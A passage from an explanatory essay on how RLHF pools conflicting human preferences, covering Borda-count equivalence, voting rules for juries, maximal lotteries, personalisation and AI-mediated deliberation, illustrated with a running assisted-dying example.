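A company could test the assumption by asking the same people again a week later. If each rater had a 60% chance of choosing the supporting answer, about 24 of the 40 opponents would switch sides, and so would about 24 of the 60 supporters. If the raters' values differ instead, hardly anyone would switch.

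For many prompts the assumption is sensible. If 60 of 100 people choose a spreadsheet formula that works and 40 choose one that doesn't, the 40 have probably made a mistake, and pooling the choices helps to correct it. But the calculation treats a 60–40 split on assisted dying the same way, and training then magnifies the gap, as with the wedding toasts. Practically every user would get the answer that supports assisted dying, including the 40% who prefer the other one. Many developers also reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice before training, according to Halpern and colleagues, so a 60–40 split is treated the same as a unanimous vote.

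### How the winning answer is chosen

With more than two answers, the result depends on how the scores combine all the comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model turns out to work like the Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores of other answers.

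The proof is short. If an answer wins more often than the reward model predicts, raising its score reduces the loss. If it wins less often, lowering its score does. Training therefore stops only when the average predicted win rate of every answer equals its actual one:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The right-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

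In an invented example, 55 of 100 people rank the supporting answer first, the balanced one second, and the opposing one third. The other 45 rank the balanced answer first, the opposing one second, and the supporting one third. The table shows the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | Supporting | Balanced | Opposing | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
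| Supporting | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Opposing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The supporting answer beats each of the others head to head, but the balanced answer has the highest Borda score and so gets the highest reward. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for the balanced answer, 0 for the supporting one and −0.99 for the opposing one. Under these scores, 63% of people would prefer the balanced answer to the supporting one, but only 45% do.

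This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many people would welcome that when a chatbot gives a view on assisted dying. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

The rule can also override a minority that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. Similarly, if most raters are healthy, a chatbot could learn to leave out information about pain relief at home when it answers a question about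 assisted dying.

The minority loses because the Borda count measures how often an answer wins but not how much the winner matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. That condition roughly holds when people differ mostly through carelessness, but not when one paragraph is vital to some readers and useless to the rest.

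A Borda score also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the model writes ten nearly identical versions of the supporting answer, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each version now wins 50.9% of its comparisons on average, while the balanced answer wins 50.0%, so the supporting answer comes first even though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

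*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda count.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least guarantees that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. A real reward model does not guarantee even this. It scores every possible answer with one set of parameters, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

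An invented example shows how this can go wrong. An answer about assisted dying can include three additions: statistics from countries that allow it, religious arguments, and advice on hospice care. Each of three equal groups of raters values a different addition at 3 points and finds the other two slightly tedious, at −1 point each. Everyone therefore prefers an answer with all three additions to one with none, by one point. But two-thirds of raters prefer an answer with none to an answer with only one.

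Suppose the reward model scores an answer by adding up a fixed weight for each addition. The company has 1,000 comparisons of each single addition with the bare answer, and 100 comparisons of the full answer with the bare one. The best fit gives each addition a weight of about −0.37, so the full answer scores 1.11 points below the bare one. The reward model therefore predicts that only 25% of people prefer the full answer, although all of them do.

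Direct comparisons are rare in this example, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when every annotator has compared every pair of answers. The theorem covers reward models that add up weighted features, trained with any of a broad class of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Training chooses weights to minimize the total loss over all comparisons, so it can get a unanimous pair wrong if that improves the fit on many others.

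The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so they may be rare. Ge and colleagues also assumed that the features are fixed, whereas developers often adjust them during training. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that richer kinds of reward model can fail in the same way, so more flexibility doesn't necessarily fix the problem. A different training method may help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard one, on both artificial and real data. A company can measure the problem by listing the pairs of answers on which all its annotators agreed and counting how many the reward model ranks the other way.

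### What a 50–50 vote hides

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people to choose between two answers that take opposite sides of a contested question, and they split evenly. Hardly any of them may care which side the chatbot takes, and they may have chosen for some minor reason such as length. Or 500 may be appalled by one answer and 500 by the other. The company can use either answer in the first case, but has good reason to look for a third answer in the second. The votes are the same in both cases, so the reward model gives the two answers equal scores.

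Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit, because different patterns of strong and weak preferences can produce the same votes.

Asking the same person a second question can help. Suppose the supporting and opposing answers each come in a short and a long version. The company first asks people to choose between the short supporting answer and the long opposing one, then between the long supporting answer and the short opposing one. In one population, people care only about length, and half prefer short answers. In the other, people care only about the position, and half are supporters.

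| | People who care about length | People who care about the position |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the supporting answer the first time | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the supporting answer the second time | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the same position both times | 0% | 100% |

Either question alone gives a 50–50 result in both populations. But someone who likes short answers picks the supporting answer on the first question and the opposing one on the second, while a committed supporter picks the supporting answer both times. To see this difference, the company has to know that two votes came from the same person, but it doesn't have to know who that person is.

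*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, and that the company can find a pair of answers that differ in any combination of those features. The paper shows that with one comparison per person, the company can learn the average of people's weights, which is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit, but not how widely the weights vary. With two comparisons per person, it can recover the whole distribution, given enough people, even if their choices are partly random. One graded comparison per person, which also records whether the preference is strong, would also be enough to recover the distribution.

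This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because Siththaranjan and colleagues allow any pattern of preferences. Ge and colleagues also give every person's set of weights the same overall size, so their method can show that someone cares more about assisted dying than about length, but not that she cares more about everything than her neighbour does. It can't show whether the chatbot's answer matters more to a dying patient than to a student writing an essay.

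Companies could learn something about how strong people's preferences are from "slightly better" and "much better" buttons, if they kept that information in training. Halpern and colleagues also mention the time people take to choose, which can indicate the same thing. Forced choices are also a problem because some people would have picked neither answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether apparent disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from answers that a two-way choice hides, or from both.

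### What 1,500 people asked for

Two datasets provide evidence of this kind of disagreement. For its 2023 DICES dataset, Google had varied groups of people judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations and kept each person's ratings separate. PRISM, from 2024, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries and recorded their conversations with language models. The participants included samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States.

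In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read PRISM participants' written answers about how an AI should behave and sorted them by the values people mentioned and whether they wanted or opposed each one.

| Trait | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
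| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users or showing bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Close to half of the participants asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for each other value. But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources and expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive or unpopular. On assisted dying, one participant might want figures from medical journals, another the arguments of churches and campaigners, and a third a blunt opinion.

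People also attached conditions to their requests, writing that an AI should do something only if the user asked for it, or should behave differently with children. A choice between two answers can't record these conditions.

These figures reflect what came to mind first. Replies averaged 40 words, so a person who didn't mention guardrails may still have wanted them. Two people who coded the same replies agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49), and the sample included few people from poorer countries. Still, 265 people volunteered that an AI shouldn't be biased or try to influence them. This is a reason to prefer the balanced answer on assisted dying, though the question they answered wasn't about that topic.

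Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. In another, a user dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Not every disagreement is a contested question, so a company that treats every minority view as a difference in values will protect some plain errors.

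### People who never rate an answer

Even if every user rated the chatbot's answer about assisted dying, the ratings would leave out people who don't use the chatbot. Suppose that 20% of adults use it, and 65% of them prefer the answer supporting assisted dying, compared with 45% of other adults. Users would then favour that answer by almost two to one, but only 49% of all adults would prefer it.

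People who don't use chatbots can still be affected by what chatbots tell others about assisted dying. If a country is about to vote on legalisation, an answer that reaches millions of voters could affect the law for everyone. Some disabled people fear that legalisation would put pressure on them, and some patients fear being refused help at the end of their lives. Doctors and nurses might have to take part. Many of these people will never see the answer, so they can't rate it.

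A company can reduce the gap by paying a random sample of adults to judge answers, including people who don't use its product. But first it has to choose which population to sample. It could sample adults in one country, adults everywhere, or mainly those whom the law would affect most, and these groups may well disagree. The company can't use the ratings to make that choice, because it has to choose before collecting them.

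### Liking an answer and wanting it for everyone

Some of these limits are mathematical. Votes don't record how strongly people feel, though better questions can recover part of that information. The other limit is normative, in that it concerns what ought to happen, and it would remain even if the company knew exactly how much every person liked every answer.

Someone can enjoy an answer without wanting a chatbot to give it to everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 people would rather read an answer that supports their view than a balanced one. The company then asks which of the two the chatbot should give to everyone who asks, including people who disagree. Of those 60, 35 now choose the balanced answer, because they wouldn't want a chatbot campaigning for the other side and think the same rule should apply to their own. The 40 who already preferred the balanced answer still choose it, so it wins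 by 75 to 25, even though nobody has changed which answer they would rather read.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a pairwise comparison mixes the two questions. A company can and should ask the second one directly, because the replies would be much better evidence about a shared policy than thumbs ratings are.

Averaged ratings would not settle whether a chatbot should leave out religious objections to assisted dying. Even if 75 of 100 people wanted them left out, believers could fairly complain that a widely used source of information was hiding their reasons. Whether the majority should get its way depends on what the company that runs the chatbot owes to the minority.

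Even if everyone agreed to count only benefits, the company would still have to choose how to combine them. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 points to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. A company that wants to spread benefits more evenly would choose the first, and one that cares only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. More data wouldn't settle which approach to take, because the example already specifies what each answer is worth to each person.

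### Most prompts are not contested

A defender of ratings can fairly reply that assisted dying is an unusual topic. People mostly agree on whether a formula works or an email is clear, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. On this view, a company should generally train on ratings and set contested questions aside.

To find contested questions, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or are judging by different standards. The researchers tested the model on Anthropic data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained on one kind of judgement at a time, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for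 helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two without labelling which was which, it explained only 53%. The drop showed that the scores also depended on information missing from the data, in this case the standard each annotator had used.

The range can also make a reward model more cautious. In the researchers' tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. On assisted dying, the same approach would tend to favour an answer that nobody hates. But it would give a small group of strongly opposed raters something close to a veto, and a company would have to decide whether they should have one.

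The test involved a known difference in instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a difference in values. Even if only one prompt in 1,000 is contested, a chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day would answer 100,000 contested ones.

Contested prompts also do not always look contested. Suppose a woman caring for her terminally ill father asks a chatbot to write an email persuading him to consider assisted dying. A filter might class this as help with writing. She can judge whether the email sounds like her, and most people would agree about its grammar. But people disagree about whether the chatbot should help her persuade him, and that decision affects her father most.

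### Answers that present several views

If raters disagree, the chatbot can present more than one view. On assisted dying, it could explain the strongest cases for and against legalisation, say where the evidence is uncertain, and let the user decide. This is probably the best default for someone who wants to understand the debate. About 10% of the people in the PRISM survey asked for different sources or viewpoints.

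A company that presents both sides of a contested question still has to decide which views to include, how much space to give each, and when a view is too poorly supported to mention. Presenting both sides may also influence people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a study in which people who had used language models extensively wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Some people will welcome this, but a campaigner on either side could reasonably object.

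Presenting several views also helps little when the chatbot has to act. The daughter has asked for one email to her father. The chatbot can write a persuasive email, suggest a gentler one that asks what he wants, or decline. It could explain the arguments for each choice, but it still has to decide whether to help her persuade him.

### A separate model for each person

Gârbacea argues that companies should stop looking for one set of preferences that suits everybody. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single model trained on the average will serve the 40% badly. A personalised model can learn each user's preferences from her past conversations or written instructions. Gârbacea reports that such models do 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a test of personalised writing and other tasks. Companies can store a small adjustment for each user instead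 of a whole model, so the cost needn't be prohibitive.

Adapting answers to each user is a strong solution to the problems of averaging when the differences are in tone, length or technical detail. If one user gets short answers and another gets long ones, neither loses anything. In the PRISM survey, 183 people wanted an AI to adapt to the user or situation and only 17 objected, which suggests some demand for this approach.

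Personalisation works less well for opinions. A chatbot that learns that a user supports assisted dying could give her more and more reasons to support it and stop mentioning the objections. Gârbacea takes this danger seriously, as well as the risks to privacy and the risk that a system will exploit a user's weaknesses to manipulate them. She thinks companies can freely personalise style and format, but should personalise answers on value-laden topics only with safeguards, such as user control and exposure to other views. In her view, factual accuracy and the treatment of content that harms third parties should stay the same for everyone.

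These limits matter most when one person's setting affects somebody else. The daughter could set her chatbot to support assisted dying and to write as persuasively as possible. Her father has no setting in her chatbot, and if he has one in his own, it doesn't affect the email she sends him. Personalisation would give her what she wants while leaving him exposed to pressure he never agreed to.

Gârbacea's rule would protect him if the email counted as harmful, but people disagree about that too. A supporter of assisted dying may see a loving daughter raising an option her father is afraid to mention, while an opponent may see her pushing a sick man towards death. Gârbacea proposes deciding what counts as harmful through open deliberation, with ways for people to contest the result. A company can let the daughter choose the tone of her emails, but it needs a common rule on whether the chatbot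 should help her persuade him, and it can't get that rule from her rating of the draft.

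## Training on group decisions about answers

A company that wants a common rule for requests like the daughter's could ask a group of people what the chatbot should do, then train the model on the group's decision. Conitzer and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, or RLCHF. It adds a step to RLHF in which an aggregation rule turns many people's judgements into one collective judgement.

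Ordinary RLHF also combines people's judgements. Its reward model tends to rank answers by their Borda scores, so a company that pools individual comparisons has in effect adopted a voting rule, usually without meaning to. Under RLCHF, the company has to choose a rule openly, and outsiders can ask why it chose that one.

### A jury ranks the answers

Conitzer and colleagues' simplest proposal is to have a jury, instead of a single annotator, rank the answers to a prompt. Each juror ranks the same answers, an aggregation rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the combined ranking. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

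The choice of rule can decide the outcome, as one of their examples shows. The example labels the answers only as A, B and C. Suppose the prompt asks about assisted dying, and A is a blunt opinion, B sets out the arguments of churches and campaigners, and C gives figures from medical journals. A jury of 23 ranks them as follows.

| Number of jurors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
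| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins.

Instant runoff first removes the answer with the fewest first-place rankings. A has eight, B has nine and C has six, so C drops out. Of the six jurors who ranked C first, four prefer A to B and two prefer B, so A beats B by 12 to 11.

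Ranked pairs starts with head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can match all three. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, which leaves B first, C second and A last.

| Rule | Ranking that trains the reward model | Majorities it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | B over C (13–10), A over B (12–11) |
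| Instant runoff | A, B, C | C over A (15–8) |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | A over B (12–11) |

The jurors hold the same opinions in every row, but the rule determines whether the chatbot would learn to favour medical figures, a blunt opinion or the campaigners' arguments.

Choosing a different rule can't remove the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that the group's order for any two options depend only on how individuals order those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these conditions. Most voting rules give up the last condition, so a third answer can change the order of the other two. A company should therefore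 announce its rule before it sees the rankings, so that it can't try several and keep the one whose winner it likes.

Like a simple majority vote, the combined ranking does not show how close the result was. Under ranked pairs, the reward model learns that B beats A, although 12 of the 23 jurors ranked A above B. A developer could give close results less weight in training, but would have to decide how much less.

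### Near-duplicate answers

If a developer samples several answers to one prompt, some will probably make the same point in different words. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Then somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under a rule that counts only first choices.

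Duplicates split the vote under that rule, but under the Borda count they can help an answer, as the ten versions of the supporting answer did. Suppose the 23 jurors also see a slightly clumsier version of B, and everyone ranks it immediately below the original. First place is now worth three points, second place two and third place one. B gets 47 points, C gets 35, A gets 32 and the clumsier version gets 24. B now wins, whereas C won before the clumsier version was added.

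Instant runoff still picks A, and ranked pairs still picks B. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. It matters more for chatbots than for restaurants, because the number of paraphrases depends on how the developer happened to sample the model. Somebody who wanted B to win could also add paraphrases on purpose.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for near-copies. It represents each answer as a point, with similar answers close together, and weights each answer by the share of the space nearest to it. The distances have to reflect meaning, since two answers about assisted dying may use almost the same words but have opposite meanings because one includes "not".

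### Mixing answers when majorities form a cycle

When majorities form a cycle, a company can also let the model give different answers at different times. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each answer so that no rival beats the mixture on average. Let *M*(*y*, *y′*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′* minus the share who prefer *y′* to *y*. The probabilities *p* must satisfy

Σ p(y) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0 for every rival answer y′

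where Σ adds up the terms for all the answers *y*. In the jury example, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin in the contest between the other two. Those margins are 3 votes for A, 7 for B and 1 for C, so the model would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Against A, the mixture loses by one vote whenever B comes up and wins by seven whenever C does, and since B comes up seven times as often, the two cancel out.

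*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies this idea to language models. A related training method, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the reward model with one that takes two answers and predicts how many people would prefer the first. Unlike a single score per answer, this kind of model can represent a cycle. The developer then trains the chatbot against versions of itself, aiming for answers that would win at least half of their comparisons with any rival chatbot's. For one prompt with a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the result is a maximal lottery.

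Halpern and colleagues also report a mathematical argument for this method. Suppose each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in benefit multiplied by η, so a larger η means more consistent choices. When η is large, the best possible chatbot provides at most about η/2 times the average benefit of a maximal lottery. For ordinary reward learning without a drift penalty, that ratio is at least about η in the worst case. No method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below η/2. These are worst-case results, so they are a poor guide to a typical prompt.

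A maximal lottery does not protect minorities in general. If 60% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the lottery always picks that answer, just as an ordinary vote would. It mixes answers only when no answer beats or ties with all the others. Adding a paraphrase of an answer can also change the probabilities, however similar the two are, although adding an exact copy makes no difference.

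Heitzig's undated slide, *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)*, describes a plan to combine people's assessments of answers using vodle, a consensus-seeking voting tool. Each person assesses every candidate answer to a prompt, and vodle turns the assessments into a probability for each answer. The probabilities for many prompts are used to train a collective preference model, which then guides fine-tuning. Heitzig, who also co-authored Conitzer's paper, reports no results.

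Random variation is easier to accept for some prompts than for others. If a million people ask about assisted dying, giving them different answers might expose the public to more of the debate than giving them all the same one. But it would be hard to justify helping one daughter persuade her father and refusing another because of a random draw.

### Predicting what a whole population would say

A jury can judge only a small share of prompts. In their other main proposal, Conitzer and colleagues train a model to predict how a particular person would rate an answer, given a description of that person. The developer then writes descriptions of *N* people who together represent everyone the chatbot affects, and combines their predicted ratings into one reward:

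R(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *fᵢ* the description of person *i*, ψ the model's prediction of that person's rating, and *W* a welfare function, which combines many ratings into one. Even if most of the real raters were under 35, the developer can include the right number of pensioners, as long as the model predicts their ratings well.

The choice of welfare function matters here, just as the choice of voting rule mattered for the jury. As a made-up example, suppose three groups of equal size rate two answers to the daughter's request from 0 to 10.

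| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive email | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Gentler email that asks what he wants | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

A company that maximises the average would choose the persuasive email, and one that protects the least satisfied group would choose the gentler one. A standard family of welfare functions covers both and the options in between:

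W = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s rating, *n* is the number of people, and α sets how much inequality counts against an answer. At α = 0 this is the average. As α grows, it approaches the lowest rating. In this example, the gentler email wins once α exceeds about 0.6.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting people give feedback in any form they like, including written comments, and training a model to convert it into ratings. A company could then use comments it has no time to read, but a model that misreads sarcasm or dialect would record some people's views less accurately than others'.

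Some of their variants use the predicted ratings to simulate a vote instead of calculating a reward. The simulated people can choose a winning answer for each prompt, which the developer then fine-tunes the chatbot to imitate. They could also choose three answers, which the chatbot would present together as typical replies. Or the developer can skip fine-tuning and hold the vote when a user sends a prompt. With 16 candidate answers and 100 simulated people, that takes 1,600 predictions before the user sees an answer.

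### Discussion before the decision

All of these methods count opinions that people already hold. In deliberation, people discuss a question, hear one another's reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Suppose one of the thirty nurses knows that the hospital changed its guidance on the drug last week. Her vote is only one of thirty, but in a discussion she can tell the other 29. A discussion can also produce an answer that wasn't on the list.

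For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five. They asked each person to write an opinion on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters used the group's opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, based on what that person had written, and a welfare function combined these predictions to select one draft.

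Groups started out divided in about half of the rounds in the main tests. In 40.8% of those rounds, at least one of the model's statements got every member's agreement. In a separate test, participants preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. That comparison favours the model, because the members had written to express their views and not to find agreement.

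To check whether the statements reflected the group's opinions or were merely well written, Bakker and colleagues also secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. So a person's opinion does affect the statement, and people whom a company leaves out will probably like the result less.

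The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest level of agreement. This is consistent with the jury example, because all the drafts were written to win agreement, and the ones with the highest predicted average also raised the lowest rating. The functions therefore tended to favor similar drafts. The choice of function should matter more when the options conflict, as when a chatbot must either write an email or decline.

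*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), extended the method into a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five discussed three questions in an hour. For each question, members wrote their opinions in private, ranked the model's draft statements, criticised the winning draft in writing, and ranked revised drafts. The system chose the winners with a voting rule that similar drafts can't distort. Across several experiments, 5,734 people took part.

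To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to be a mediator, trained them, and paid them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the model's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The model's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the model's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view. A professional mediator might have done better than a briefly trained volunteer.

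The criticism stage helped. In three sets of groups, 64–68% of people preferred the revised statement to the first one. People might favour a revision just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised drafts ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked the drafts that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

Members' views also moved closer together after these sessions, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. Support for the majority position grew, although the revised statements incorporated minority criticisms. The researchers found no sign that bias in the model caused the shifts. But if one model mediated thousands of groups, a bias too small to detect in a study could shift all their views in the same direction.

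Participants never spoke to one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The lack of conversation seems to matter more when a town is deciding where to build a hospital, because its residents have to go on living together, than when strangers are judging a chatbot's answers. But the strangers might still take a disabled member's fears more seriously if they heard her explain them.

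### Leike's simulated mini-publics

A mini-public is a small, randomly chosen group of citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Conversations with chatbots raise far too many value questions to convene a mini-public for each, so he proposed training models to imitate such groups. He presented this as his own idea, not OpenAI's plan.

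The company would collect prompts that raise value questions, such as political topics and grey areas in its content policy. It would then record people from varied backgrounds discussing them, using AI assistants to look up facts. Each participant would write a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views. The company would fine-tune a model to imitate each participant when given that participant's text. For a new question, copies of the model given different backgrounds would discuss it, and an aggregation rule would turn the discussion into a decision.

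Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that lets a user challenge it. Clicking it would start a simulated discussion, which the user could read or join. If the result went against the chatbot's answer, the user could send the case to human reviewers, and the company could use it in training. The number of people who clicked wouldn't decide the result, so very active users would have less influence than they have over thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

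He suggests that the simulated people could reach a decision by talking until they found a compromise, holding a ranked vote, or using quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each person gets a fixed number of credits and spends one credit for one vote on a question, four for two votes, or nine for three. This lets people put more votes behind what matters most to them. Real voters might secretly buy and sell votes, but a developer can stop simulated ones from doing so. Quadratic voting could help a minority with a lot at stake, such as disabled people who fear pressure to end their lives, if the simulation correctly predicts how much they care.

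Leike lists many drawbacks of his own proposal. Language models reproduce stereotypes, and it is hard to simulate how people change their minds. Most people would take no part in the process and wouldn't understand the technology. If a decision went badly, engineers could inspect the discussion and fix the system, but no one could be held accountable because no person would have made the decision. He wants real people to make the important decisions and the simulation to serve as a less expensive approximation for the rest.

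### Choosing prompts, people and numbers

The company has to decide which prompts to send to a group. Disagreement among raters is a useful sign that a prompt should go to one, but it can miss prompts like the daughter's. The company could also ask reviewers to read a random sample of prompts and pick out those where the answer affects someone other than the user.

The developer then has to decide who sits in the group. Conitzer and colleagues mention random samples balanced to match the population, elected representatives, and systems in which people delegate their vote to someone they trust. Small children can't easily take part, so somebody would have to represent them. The people a decision affects most might deserve extra seats. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the weight of each group should itself be decided democratically.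 Somebody still has to choose who makes that first decision, but a public choice is easier to challenge than one made inside a company.

A group of five is large enough to write a statement for its own members but too small to set a policy for everyone. Suppose 60% of adults think the chatbot should write only the gentler email. The majority of a randomly chosen group would share that view 68% of the time in groups of five, 84% in groups of 23, and 98% in groups of 101.

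Larger groups and longer discussions cost more. The table uses Bakker and colleagues' average pay of £15 an hour. It assumes five minutes to rank the answers to one prompt, and 20 minutes per question for a mediated discussion, as in the Habermas Machine sessions.

| Method | Pay per prompt | Pay for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator ranks the answers | £1.25 | £1,250 |
| 100 jurors rank the answers | £125 | £125,000 |
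| 100 people discuss the prompt in groups of five | £500 | £500,000 |

Recruitment, software and checking would add to these figures, but 1,000 discussions would still cost roughly as much as one of the smaller contracts for preference data that Lambert describes, so a large chatbot company could afford them. Bakker and colleagues' whole study cost about £46,000. A company with less money can have juries vote on most contested prompts and hold discussions only for those where the juries are closely divided or one group strongly objects.

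### Extending a thousand decisions to millions of prompts

A thousand decisions would cover very few of the prompts a chatbot receives, so the reward model has to generalize from them to the rest. Suppose a group decides that the chatbot should write only a gentle email about assisted dying. The next user wants to persuade her father to stop driving, and another wants to persuade her father to move into a care home. The group may have objected to any pressure on a sick parent, or only to pressure about death, and its ranking of three emails is consistent with both.

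Bakker and colleagues' model wrote statements that beat the average human opinion 76% of the time on subjects that were not in its training, compared with 78% on familiar subjects. This is encouraging, but the model had an easier task than a chatbot trained on 1,000 group decisions would have. Participants had written their opinions on each new question before the model drafted anything, whereas the chatbot would have to guess what people think about the care home without asking them.

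A company can measure how well the reward model predicts group decisions by keeping 200 of the 1,000 decisions out of training and checking how often the model picks the same answer as the group. Some of the 200 should cover topics absent from the other 800, since a reward model may do worse on new topics, such as care homes, than on ones it was trained on, such as assisted dying. The company can then send groups more prompts on the topics where the model does badly. It should also check that ordinary ratings don't outweigh the group's decisions, because 1,000 decisions can have little effect on a reward model that also learns from a million clicks.

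Asking the group for reasons would help too. If its members say that nobody should use a chatbot to pressure a sick person, that reason also covers the care home. It is also close to a rule, which a company can use in training more directly than a ranking.

### Simulated people and real ones

Predicted ratings and simulated discussions depend on how well a model can represent people who aren't there. An error about a small group can change a decision even if the predictions are accurate for most people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disabled people make up 20% of the population, and that 30% of them and 52% of everyone else would allow the persuasive email. Overall support is then about 48%. If the model's prediction is right for everyone else but is 60% for disabled people, the predicted overall support is about 54%, which reverses the decision.

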